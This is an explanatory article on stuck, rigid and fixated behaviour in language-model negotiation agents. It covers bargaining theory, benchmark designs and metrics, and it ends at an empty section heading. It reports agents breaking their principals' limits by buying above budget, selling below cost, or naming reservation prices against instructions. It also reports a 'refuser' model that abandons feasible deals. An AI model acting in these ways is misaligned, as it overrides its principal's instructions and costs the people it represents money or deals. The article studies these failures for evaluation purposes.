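# Stuck and inflexible behaviour in automated negotiation: prevention, detection, human intervention and training

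## What it means for an automated negotiation to be stuck

In automated negotiation, a computer program makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The other side, which may be a person or another program, is called the counterpart. For a long time, these programs exchanged only numbers under fixed rules. Many newer ones are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can negotiate in ordinary sentences.

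Some principals already use automated negotiators. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models acted for both buyers and sellers in a classified-ads marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in one week without human intervention, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents negotiating supplier contracts for firms. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent that concedes too easily costs its principal money, while one that never concedes can lose the whole deal, which is the usual worry about a stuck agent. But an agent that refuses to concede may also be doing its job,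 and telling the two cases apart requires a few terms from bargaining theory.

### The sale of a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models negotiating the sale of a house. Both sides see an asking price of $240,000 and the same recent sales of similar homes nearby. Privately, the seller will take no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Each limit is a reservation value, the worst terms that a party should accept. It normally depends on the party's outside alternative, which is what that party gets if the talks fail. A seller with a firm bid of $225,000 from someone else has no reason to take less from this buyer.

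Most experiments have the parties take turns, a format that economists call alternating offers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses a version built for language models, in which the seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two go back and forth for at most ten rounds. An agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, or quit. Offers are separate from messages, so it is clear whether a price is a binding proposal. The talks end when an agent accepts or quits, or when the rounds run out.

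The prices between $225,000 and $235,000 form the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. A party's surplus is what it gains beyond its reservation value. At $228,000, the seller's surplus is $3,000 and the buyer's is $7,000. The total is $10,000 at any price in the zone, so the price only affects how the parties divide it.

Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. When only the price is at stake, every price in the zone is Pareto-optimal, but with a second issue some deals are not. Suppose the parties must also settle the handover date, and that an early handover is worth $4,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $1,000. A sale at $230,000 with a late handover gives each side $5,000. A sale at $232,000 with an early handover gives the buyer $7,000 and the seller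 $6,000, so both should prefer it. People miss such trades too. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with several terms and reached on average 87% of the largest joint surplus available.

If the two limits are reversed, so that the seller needs at least $235,000 and the buyer can pay at most $225,000, the zone of possible agreement is empty. At $230,000 each party would be $5,000 worse off than with no deal, and any other price only moves the loss from one to the other. A good agent walks away here, ending the talks without a deal. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways for the zone to be empty. Either every possible contract breaks a condition that a party will not relax, or some contracts meet all such conditions but none is better for both parties than their outside alternatives.

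Neither party can tell whether their limits are compatible, because each knows only its own. When the limits are incompatible, a smaller gap between them makes the talks look more like a hard bargain that could still succeed.

### Two right results and two errors

A negotiation can end with or without a deal, and the case can be feasible (a zone of possible agreement exists) or infeasible (no such zone exists), which gives four possible results.

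| | Feasible: seller needs $225,000, buyer can pay $235,000 | Infeasible: seller needs $235,000, buyer can pay $225,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal** | Right, if the price lies in the zone | Error: at least one party loses by it |
| **No deal** | Error: the parties missed a good deal | Right: correct refusal |

The deal rate, the share of talks that end in a deal, mixes all four. Bergemann and colleagues gave every pair of models 400 feasible and 200 infeasible cases. With that mix, an agent that closes every feasible case and walks away from every infeasible one has a deal rate of 67%, the same as an agent that misses 100 good deals and signs 100 bad ones. An agent that agrees to everything has a deal rate of 100%.

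Bergemann and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the infeasible cases when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. Newer models seem much better at avoiding bad deals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models against a scripted counterpart, and 12 of them never made a deal in an infeasible case. Part of the improvement could come from the scripted opponent, which may be easier to resist than a strong model.

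Even among feasible cases, the deal rate is a weak measure of skill. Zhang and colleagues also tested a crude rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation value with each offer. It closed 99.9% of the feasible cases, about as many as the best language models, but kept only 39% of the available surplus, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A missed deal also doesn't show who was at fault. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives. One requested a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and a single "no" sent every group back to its fallback payoff. The voters made no mistakes: they refused all 83 offers that would have left some group with fewer points and approved all 37 that helped every group. Yet two of the four available plans would have helped every group, and the proposer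 picked one of those in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, it did so in 31 of 60. Anyone who looked only at the vetoes would have called the voters rigid and tried to make them accept more offers, which would have made things worse.

### Four ways of getting stuck

An agent is stuck when its own behaviour prevents a deal that both parties should want, or holds them to a poor deal when they could reach a better one. The house sale could go wrong in each of the following ways.

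The agents may repeat themselves until the rounds run out. The buyer's agent writes for the sixth time, "My client's offer remains $226,000," and the seller's agent replies, "And my client's price remains $234,000." Both figures lie inside the zone, so either agent could have ended the talks at a profit by accepting the other's figure. This is deadlock, in which talks continue without progress towards a deal or a decision to stop. Deadlock can also occur while the offers are changing. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), an experiment in which agents for automated and human-driven vehicles bargained over a shared road, two aggressive agents adjusted their claims for five rounds without ever making them compatible, and a fallback rule divided the road.

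An agent may also refuse early and permanently. For example, the buyer's agent opens at $224,000, and the seller's agent replies that this is less than its client could ever take and ends the talks. This is a mistake with the original limits, since the buyer could have gone $11,000 higher. It does no harm if the limits are reversed, although the seller's agent could hardly have known that after one bid. Early exits need not come from toughness. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the buyer that conceded fastest, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, also had the shortest talks and the lowest deal rate, 86%. Conceding is also different from being flexible, because a flexible agent considers any of several acceptable outcomes but never goes below its reservation value.

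Fixation, where an agent settles on an outcome that stands out and stops looking for a better one, is harder to spot because the talks may well end in a deal. Suppose the seller's agent in the house sale offers the early handover for $232,000, and the buyer's agent suggests that it would be fair to meet in the middle, at $230,000 with the late handover. If the seller agrees, the buyer ends up $2,000 worse off than under the first proposal and the seller $1,000 worse off. An equal split is not always a mistake, though. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), where pairs of agents shared resources between projects with different needs, both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and just under half of those rounds had a suboptimal result. Agents can also settle on an outcome other than the middle. People in the house sale typically settled at $230,000, but Shah and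 colleagues found that two small OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept.

Finally, the two sides may each insist on a different idea of fairness. The buyer's agent argues that a fair price is what similar houses nearby have fetched, which is $227,000. The seller's agent argues that it is halfway between the buyer's first bid and the asking price, which is $232,000. Both prices are in the zone and both principles are reasonable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls this problem normative disagreement and describes the rival principles as welfare functions, formulas that rank outcomes by how well the parties do. One formula might add up everyone's gains, while another might count only the gains of whoever gains least. The disagreement does not arise in a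 purely cooperative game, but it becomes an obstacle when the bargaining problem is asymmetric, so that different principles favour different outcomes. The offers may look just like plain repetition, but a small concession may not help if each agent regards any departure from its own rule as unfair. It helps if an agent can work with more than one rule.

### Why some good deals must fail

Never missing a feasible deal is too strict a standard for an agent, because even perfectly rational bargainers miss some. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for one seller, one buyer and one object in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Their proof assumes that each party knows its own reservation value but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a good deal exists. Either party may stay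 out if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the trade. Under these conditions no set of rules, whether alternating offers, sealed bids or a mediator, produces a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Each side gains by misstating its limit. A buyer who could pay $235,000 would get a better price if the seller believed the limit was $229,000, and the seller has the same incentive to overstate the lowest price they would accept. To close every worthwhile deal, a scheme would have to give each side a large enough share of the surplus to make honesty their best option. On average, those shares add up to more than the sale creates, so somebody else would have to cover the difference.

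Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the smallest sufficient subsidy is ∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt, where F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's limit is below a price t, and 1 − F₂(t) is the probability that the buyer's limit is above it. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible limit to the seller's highest. If each party in the house sale knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $260,000, the subsidy is $10,000 per negotiation.

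Without a subsidy, the best possible scheme for such evenly spread values makes a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range. In the house sale, that is $15,000 of a $60,000 range, and the limits are only $10,000 apart, so the house stays unsold. In one simple game that achieves this best result, both parties name a price at the same moment and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both play as well as they can, the seller with a limit of $225,000 names about $231,700 and the buyer with a limit of $235,000 names about $228,300. They miss a good deal, though neither was stubborn or foolish in weighing a better price against the risk of losing the sale.

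In this example the best scheme fails in 7 of every 16 feasible cases. The loss in money is much smaller, about 16% of the possible gains, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. For other distributions, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss need not exceed half of the gains as long as the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The problem also shrinks as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, as many earlier papers reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* found. It disappears if everyone knows from the start that a particular price is acceptable to both sides. For example, if the seller's limit is certainly below $230,000 and the buyer's is certainly above it, they can always trade at $230,000.

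Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested closed well over 90% of feasible cases. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns two self-interested parties, because the models' counterpart was a script that moves towards its own limit by formula, whether or not that is wise. An agent can also avoid missed deals by revealing its limit. Several of the models that Shah and colleagues tested did this as sellers, often naming their reservation price early, against instructions. A developer who demands zero failures will tend to get agents like that, or agents that sign bad deals. It is more sensible to demand that an agent miss few feasible deals, especially those with a large surplus, while keeping to its principal's limit and walking away when the zone of possible agreement is empty.

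## Testing a price negotiator for rigidity

To find out whether an agent is too rigid, a developer has to make it negotiate many times in cases with a known right result. The developer first chooses feasible and infeasible cases and gives every agent the same counterpart, then records each offer, computes measures from the record, and changes what the agent knows to find the cause of its failures. A shortcut at any step can make an agent look more or less rigid than it is. The tests in this section cover only price, so they cannot show whether an agent overlooks a better trade across several terms.

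### Choosing the cases

Whether a refusal is right depends on both parties' limits, so the developer has to set both. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated but Risky Game* by varying the buyer's budget. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate what each one had cost the seller. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the cost. The researchers instructed the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could and reject anything above its budget, and the seller's agent to get the highest price it could and never sell below cost.

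Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products at five budget levels. The following cases use one of those products, a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596.

| Budget level | Buyer's budget for the Camry | Prices within both limits |
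|---|---|---|
| High (120% of retail) | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Mid (halfway between cost and retail) | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
| Wholesale (the seller's cost) | $21,596 | $21,596 only, with no gain for either side |
| Low (80% of the seller's cost) | $17,277 | None |

At the low budget, no deal is possible unless one agent breaks its limit, so the buyer's agent should leave. At the wholesale budget, the buyer's agent loses nothing by leaving.

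Zhu and colleagues limited each negotiation to 30 rounds and counted it as a deadlock if it reached that limit without an agreement or an explicit rejection. The deadlock rate is the share of all negotiations that deadlocked. Deadlock was most common among the weaker buyer models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters. These buyers often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

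The buyer's mistake is that it doesn't leave the negotiation. Teaching it to concede more wouldn't help, because a buyer with $17,277 has nothing useful to concede to a seller who paid $21,596. A more yielding agent might do something worse, such as spending money that its principal does not have. Some of the models did this, as shown by the shares of all negotiations that ended in a forbidden deal.

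| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer overspent at the retail or high budget, so if each budget level had the same number of talks, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of the talks at the three lower levels. It was also the model most prone to deadlock, so a single agent can be too persistent in some talks and too soft in others. Sales below cost were also most common at the low budget, where Qwen2.5-7B made them in almost 18.5% of talks. o4-mini sometimes sold at a loss at the low budget, but never at any other.

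A single deadlock rate across all budgets combines two different errors. At the three higher budgets a deadlock is a missed deal, while at the low budget it is a failure to walk away. A developer should report the two separately, because a change that reduces one could easily increase the other.

### Fixing the counterpart

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, only the buyer could end the talks. After each round, GPT-4o classified the buyer's latest message as accepting, rejecting or continuing. A seller that refuses every reasonable bid could therefore raise the deadlock rate of the buyers it negotiates with.

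The choice of counterpart also affected prices. The average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A buyer's agent that wins small discounts may therefore simply have faced strong sellers.

For TERMS-Bench, described in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the second model with a program. In each case the program draws a reservation value, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. These are hidden from the agent under test, but the testers know them and can therefore tell whether a deal was possible and what a good negotiator could have earned.

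The program never accepts an offer from the agent that lies beyond the program's own limit. It is more likely to accept an offer within the limit if the offer is better, its own urgency is higher or the deadline is closer. If it does not accept, it usually makes a new offer that moves part of the way from its previous offer to its limit, with some random noise. It never takes back a concession. From the middle of the talks onwards it may also walk away, but only if the agent's current offer lies beyond the program's limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the program's decision into words but cannot change it.

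This counterpart has six versions. In some, the tone of its messages matches its hidden stance, while in others the tone is noncommittal, noisy or threatening. The versions also differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent offers.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version in 100 ordinary feasible cases, 100 feasible cases with a more urgent counterpart, and 100 infeasible cases. Each model faced 1,800 cases in total, of which 600 were infeasible. The agent was the buyer in half of the cases and made the opening offer in half. The infeasible cases reused the random draws for stance and urgency from the ordinary feasible ones, so a difference in behaviour between the two sets is unlikely to come from chance differences between opponents.

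Twelve of the 13 models were at or near the frontier in May 2026. The other was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, included for comparison.

### Recording how the talks end

The record should contain every price, message and decision, the offer on the table at the time, and who ended the talks and how. In TERMS-Bench, the agent states its decision separately from its message. If the agent's reply is unreadable, the software accepts the counterpart's offer if it is at least as good as no deal, and otherwise offers the agent's reservation value. Zhang and colleagues log these substitutions as violations. Without that log, a developer could mistake the software's repeated offers for the agent's.

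GPT-4o-mini shows why it matters how a negotiation ends. It closed only 52% of the feasible cases, while each of the other 12 models closed at least 95%. It missed the rest by rejecting and leaving, not by holding out until time ran out. None of its talks reached the round limit, and the counterpart never walked away. GPT-4o-mini rejected and left in 65.2% of all 1,800 cases. Infeasible cases account for 33.3 percentage points of this, and the remaining 31.9 points, about 570 cases, are the feasible deals it missed.

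GPT-4o-mini would have a perfect score here on the deadlock rate that Zhu and colleagues use. It would also score perfectly on the infeasible cases, since it ended every one of them itself without a deal, and the problem shows up only in the feasible cases.

Zhang and colleagues call an agent that bargains this way a "refuser". For example, suppose that prices can range from $0 to $100 and a buyer's agent can pay up to $51.60. The seller would accept as little as $30.90, but the agent doesn't know this, and the seller opens by demanding $90. Because the demand is $38.40 more than the buyer can pay, the agent concludes that no deal is possible and leaves. It misses a deal that both sides could have accepted, since the zone of possible agreement is $20.70 wide.

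An opening demand is weak evidence of a negotiator's limit, especially in TERMS-Bench, which randomly varies how far from its limit the counterpart opens. Suppose, ignoring noise, that this seller closes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each new offer. Its next four demands would be $72.27, $59.86, $51.17 and $45.09, and the third is already low enough for the buyer to accept. The buyer's agent could also bid $35 before then. Under the rules of TERMS-Bench, the seller would not walk away, because the bid is above its $30.90 limit, and it might accept, giving the buyer a surplus of $16.60. Leaving at once gets the agent nothing and avoids no risk.

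The stronger models commonly have the opposite habit of staying in negotiations that cannot produce a deal. Claude Opus 4.7 made no deal in any infeasible case, but it rejected and left in only 2.6% of all cases, or about 47, so it ended at most 8% of the 600 infeasible cases itself. In nearly all the other infeasible cases, the simulated counterpart walked out. Staying did no harm in this test because extra rounds carried no penalty. Against a counterpart that never walks away, an agent with this habit might well continue to the round limit.

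A developer should check the offers as well as the deals. In the infeasible cases, Grok 4.20 broke its own price limit in 3% to 7% of talks, depending on the version of the counterpart. None of these breaches led to a deal, but some might have with another counterpart.

### Measuring rigidity from the offers

How the talks ended says little about how the agent moved before that. Shah and colleagues propose a single number for this, the Concession-Rigidity Index, which they computed for people and models in the house sale. They fit an S-shaped curve to the offers of one side:

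offer in round x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the curve starts near one price, moves, and levels off near another. The number d is the middle of the movement and b is half its full size. The number a sets how quickly the movement happens, and c shifts it earlier or later. More than half of the movement takes place in a window that is 1.32/|a| rounds long. If the talks last T rounds, the index is the share of them outside this window:

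CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| T)

In a six-round negotiation, if a is 0.6, the window lasts 2.2 rounds and the index is 1 − 2.2/6, or about 0.63. If a is 0.25, the window lasts 5.28 rounds and the index is 0.12. The index is therefore higher for an agent that concedes in one short burst than for one that concedes steadily.

This index describes timing reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of harmful rigidity. When people negotiated in ordinary language, they scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, higher than most of the models, although they typically split the surplus evenly. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score in those talks, 0.74 as a seller, which makes it the most rigid by this index, yet it typically sold at its limit and so gave away the whole surplus.

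The formula does not include b, so a buyer who raises a bid by $10 over the whole negotiation gets the same score as one who raises it by $10,000 with the same timing.

Shah and colleagues also describe the index in words, as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an earlier offer, but the formula calculates something different. Suppose a buyer bids about $220,100, $220,500, $222,700, $227,300, $229,500 and $229,900. Each bid is higher than the one before, so the fraction is zero. But these bids follow the curve with a = 1, for which the formula gives 0.78, more than any human average in the study.

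The index works worst when an agent never changes its offer. If the buyer bids $226,000 six times, the curve fits perfectly with b equal to zero and any value of a, so the fitting software could return a score near 1, near 0 or below 0. In six-round talks, any a below 0.22 makes the index negative, although Shah and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1.

The constant 1.32 is also inconsistent with the paper's derivation. Shah and colleagues put the ends of the window where the speed of concession has dropped to half its peak, which would make the window about 1.76/|a| rounds long. A constant of 1.32 is correct for the points where the curve bends most sharply, at two-thirds of the peak speed. Using 1.76 lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.51.

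The paper's appendix offers an alternative index that treats the agent as actively conceding whenever its speed is above some fraction of its own maximum, such as a tenth. This version does stay between 0 and 1. But the size of the movement also cancels out here, and the index is undefined for an agent that never moves, because its maximum speed is zero. The two versions can give very different scores. If the buyer with a equal to 0.6 makes its main move in the middle of the six rounds, it scores 0.63 on the original index and 0 on the alternative.

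Each curve is also fitted to little data. The talks in the study lasted five or six turns on average, and with so few offers, the four fitted parameters can reflect noise as easily as strategy.

A developer can also use simpler measures that are easier to interpret, such as a count of the agent's consecutive repeated offers, or how far it moved as a share of the distance between its opening offer and its limit. The clearest sign of an error is refusing a last-round offer that was better than no deal. Refusing the same offer earlier may just be bargaining.

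### Scoring feasible and infeasible cases

For feasible cases, the main score in TERMS-Bench is the share of the available surplus that the agent wins, counting a missed deal as zero. It equals the deal rate multiplied by the agent's average share in closed deals. For GPT-4o-mini, that is 0.522 × 0.363, or about 19%. For infeasible cases, the main score is the share of cases that end in a deal, which should be zero. Only Qwen3.6-Plus scored above zero, with one deal in 600.

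| Agent | Feasible cases closed | Share of surplus in closed deals | Share of surplus in all feasible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Rule: concede 1% of the remaining distance | 92.2% | 30% | 27% |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from ByteDance, closed the most deals of any model but won much less from them than Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1, from Zhipu, missed more deals than any other frontier model, yet it came second on surplus because it did best in the deals it closed. Its missed deals may partly result from hard bargaining, and training it only to close more deals might lower its total surplus. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a rule that hardly changes its offer, and hard bargaining doesn't explain this, because the model won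 little even when it reached a deal.

An average over easy and hard cases can be misleading. Factors that make a case harder include a narrow zone of possible agreement and an aggressive counterpart. Between the easiest and hardest groups of cases, every model's share of the surplus fell by 27% to 58% in relative terms. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place, with 78% of the surplus, to fifth, with 45%.

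Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 of the models using the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The zone of possible agreement typically covered 1.3% of the permitted price range, compared with 24.6% in the main test, though the agents also saw a reference price for each product. Claude Opus 4.6 won 71% of the surplus, about the same as before, but GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 19% to 9%. An agent that passes a test with wide zones may therefore fail on a realistic catalogue.

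In another variant, the agent played a merchant with costs to cover. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the talks, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. It missed 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. Making GPT-4o-mini less willing to leave would probably have added bad deals as well as good ones.

### Finding the cause

An agent may lose value because it misjudges the counterpart, lacks information that nobody could have had, or makes poor use of what it knows. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes by repeating the same cases with more information.

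The agent first negotiates as usual. It then repeats the cases with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, which the testers can calculate from the program's formulas and the offers so far. In a third run, it receives the true values. Finally, the testers replace the agent with a computed policy that is close to the best possible against this program.

Suppose a buyer's agent in the house sale earns $4,000 on average in the ordinary talks, $4,500 when given the correct probabilities, and $6,000 when given the true values, while the computed policy earns $7,000. The agent falls $3,000 short. It loses $500 to poor inference, $1,500 to uncertainty that remained even with the correct probabilities, and $1,000 to poor control, meaning that it chose badly even with the true values. The published breakdown of the shortfall for four models is as follows.

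| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

A negative figure for inference means that the agent did worse with the correct probabilities than without them. The negative figure for control means that Claude Opus 4.7, when given the true values, earned more than the computed policy. It could do so because the policy uses probabilities over a coarse grid of values, while the model had the exact values. The control figures therefore depend on how good this reference policy is, and they may make a model look better than it is.

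Even so, the models differ greatly. In the example with the $90 demand, learning that the seller would go down to $30.90 should be enough to keep the buyer's agent negotiating. But this kind of information recovered very little of the value GPT-4o-mini lost. Better guesses about its counterparts would not fix that, so a developer would have to change how the model decides whether to bid or leave. Claude Opus 4.7 used such information well when it had it, and its losses, some of them unavoidable, came from not having it.

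The tone of the messages is another possible cause. Two pairs of counterpart versions use the same price formulas and differ only in whether their messages express their stance. All 13 models won less of the surplus with the expressive messages, by about 1 to 7 percentage points, even though honest messages should help the agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes their behaviour brittle. A developer can check this by running the same cases with and without expressive messages.

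The agent's own limit can also affect its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard for the same products, although a larger budget is no reason to pay more. Average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. An agent that looks flexible with a generous limit may behave differently with a tight one.

### When neither side moves

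The best models closed almost every feasible case in TERMS-Bench, but the simulated counterpart keeps conceding, so an agent can get a deal by waiting. Two of these models might not close as many cases with each other.

The rule that concedes only 1% of the remaining distance closed 92.2% of the feasible cases, mostly by waiting for the counterpart to move. In nearly all of these deals the rule accepted the counterpart's price, and the counterpart accepted the rule's price in only about 0.1% of the talks. The program's formula for new offers makes this easy, because the program concedes less when the agent has recently made large concessions but not when the agent keeps its price unchanged. Aggressive versions of the program become less likely to accept a rigid agent's offers, but their own prices keep moving towards the agent's.

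If two agents with the 1% rule negotiate the house sale, the seller's agent might open at $240,000 and the buyer's at $220,000, each $15,000 from its own limit. Each accepts any price within its limit. After ten concessions each, the seller's agent would still demand about $238,600 and the buyer's would still bid about $221,400. They would need 41 concessions each to reach a deal, while two agents that concede 30% of the remaining distance each time would need only two. Against the simulated counterpart, the two rules' deal rates differ by less than eight percentage points.

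Testing two models against each other avoids this blind spot, but makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure. Zhu and colleagues found deadlocks in such negotiations, though with models from 2025 and earlier. It makes sense to find an agent's faults with a scripted counterpart first, then pair the agent with a copy of itself and with other models to see how often the faults coincide.

A developer can also test the agent against a script that never concedes. Suppose the buyer's limit is $235,000 and the scripted seller demands $234,000 in every round. If the buyer has no better alternative, its agent should accept by the last round, since a surplus of $1,000 is better than none. If the seller demands $236,000 instead, the agent should leave. An agent that keeps bidding until time runs out in both cases fails to end a negotiation when it should, and one that accepts both prices does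 not keep to its limit. An agent that leaves both talks may be a refuser like GPT-4o-mini. Refusing $234,000 can be reasonable, however, if a firm bargains with the same supplier every month, because it may not want to teach the supplier that refusing to concede works. The developer therefore has to decide before the test whether the case is a single sale or one of many.

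## Finding fixation when several things are negotiated at once

When the parties bargain over delivery dates, warranties or shared equipment as well as price, they can agree on a deal that is good for both and overlook another that is better for both. To detect this, the tester has to compare the deal with the other possible deals, because it doesn't show up in the deal rate or the agent's record of concessions.

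### An equal split and a better trade

Suppose two workshops must divide a delivery of 10 sheets of steel and 10 sheets of copper, and neither gets anything unless they agree. Workshop A earns $8 from each sheet of steel and $2 from each sheet of copper, while workshop B earns $2 from steel and $8 from copper.

| Division | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each metal to each workshop | $50 | $50 | $100 |
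| All the steel to A, all the copper to B | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| Everything to A | $100 | $0 | $100 |

An agent that proposes half of each metal seems reasonable, and its counterpart has good reason to accept because $50 is better than nothing, but both workshops could earn more. Each sheet of copper that A swaps for a sheet of B's steel earns each workshop another $6, so after five swaps both have $80. Giving everything to A is also Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps B would hurt A, but the total is no higher than with the equal split. A tester therefore needs to look at both the total and how the parties share it.

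When a contract also sets a price, only its other terms can change the total surplus, as in the house sale. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 160 tasks of this kind, such as renting an apartment with a negotiable lease length. The agents ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, depending on the model, but their deals captured on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint surplus. Fixation may not explain all of this loss, because most tasks had several buyers, sellers or products, and an agent could also lose surplus by choosing the wrong partner.

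### A game with a known best plan

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins of Stanford University studied such losses in a game where the best joint plan is always known. Two agents play four rounds, buying from a common pool of three resources, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has $18 per round and three private projects that turn particular mixtures of resources into points. Unspent money is worth nothing. The agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time, without being bound by what they said. If they ask for more of a resource than the pool contains, which the researchers call an overdraw, both score zero for the round.

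The compatibility ratio measures how well the agents' interests fit together. It is the largest joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, some plan gives each agent the most it could earn. At 0.5, the two agents together can earn only as much as one could earn alone.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, none of which is a flagship today. They formed six pairings, three of which matched a model with a copy of itself. The 12 conditions covered every combination of three compatibility ratios, a stable or changing partner, and fixed or changing projects. Each pairing played 10 games in each condition, for a total of 720 games.

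Yao and colleagues first gave each model, working alone, both agents' projects and one attempt to find the best joint plan. They kept only the scenarios that every model solved, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain why pairs did badly. They also had pairs of identical models play without messages. Talking raised joint efficiency, the share of the best joint reward that a pair earned, from 18% to 63% at a ratio of 0.5, from 29% to 75% at 0.8, and from 57% to 87% at 1.0, but pairs that talked still missed part of the available reward.

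| Pair | Efficiency at 0.5 | Efficiency at 0.8 | Efficiency at 1.0 | Overdraws at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% | 22.7% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% | 30.0% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% | 16.9% |
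| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 29.4% |

Agents can fall short at a low ratio without making a mistake, because the solo test asked for the best joint total, while the game told each agent to maximise its own reward. In one published scenario, with a ratio of 0.54, both agents mainly need stone. The best joint total is 29 points, but if each agent may buy only two kinds of resource, as in the published example of the rules, every way of reaching it gives one agent 27 points and the other 2. A pair that settles on 18 and 9 falls short of that total, but the agent with 9 has no reason to prefer 2. Dividing the stone equally, five units each, is a mistake, because it earns the agents 9 and 13 points, while a division into four and six would earn them 9 and 18.

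The agents could also average 14.5 points each by taking turns at the 27 points, but they hardly ever did. In games with fixed projects, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and it changed every round in only 2.2% of games.

At a ratio of 1.0, the same plan is best for both agents, so conflicting interests cannot explain lost reward. Pairs of Qwen models still lost 24% of the available reward at this ratio.

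### Four causes of poor results

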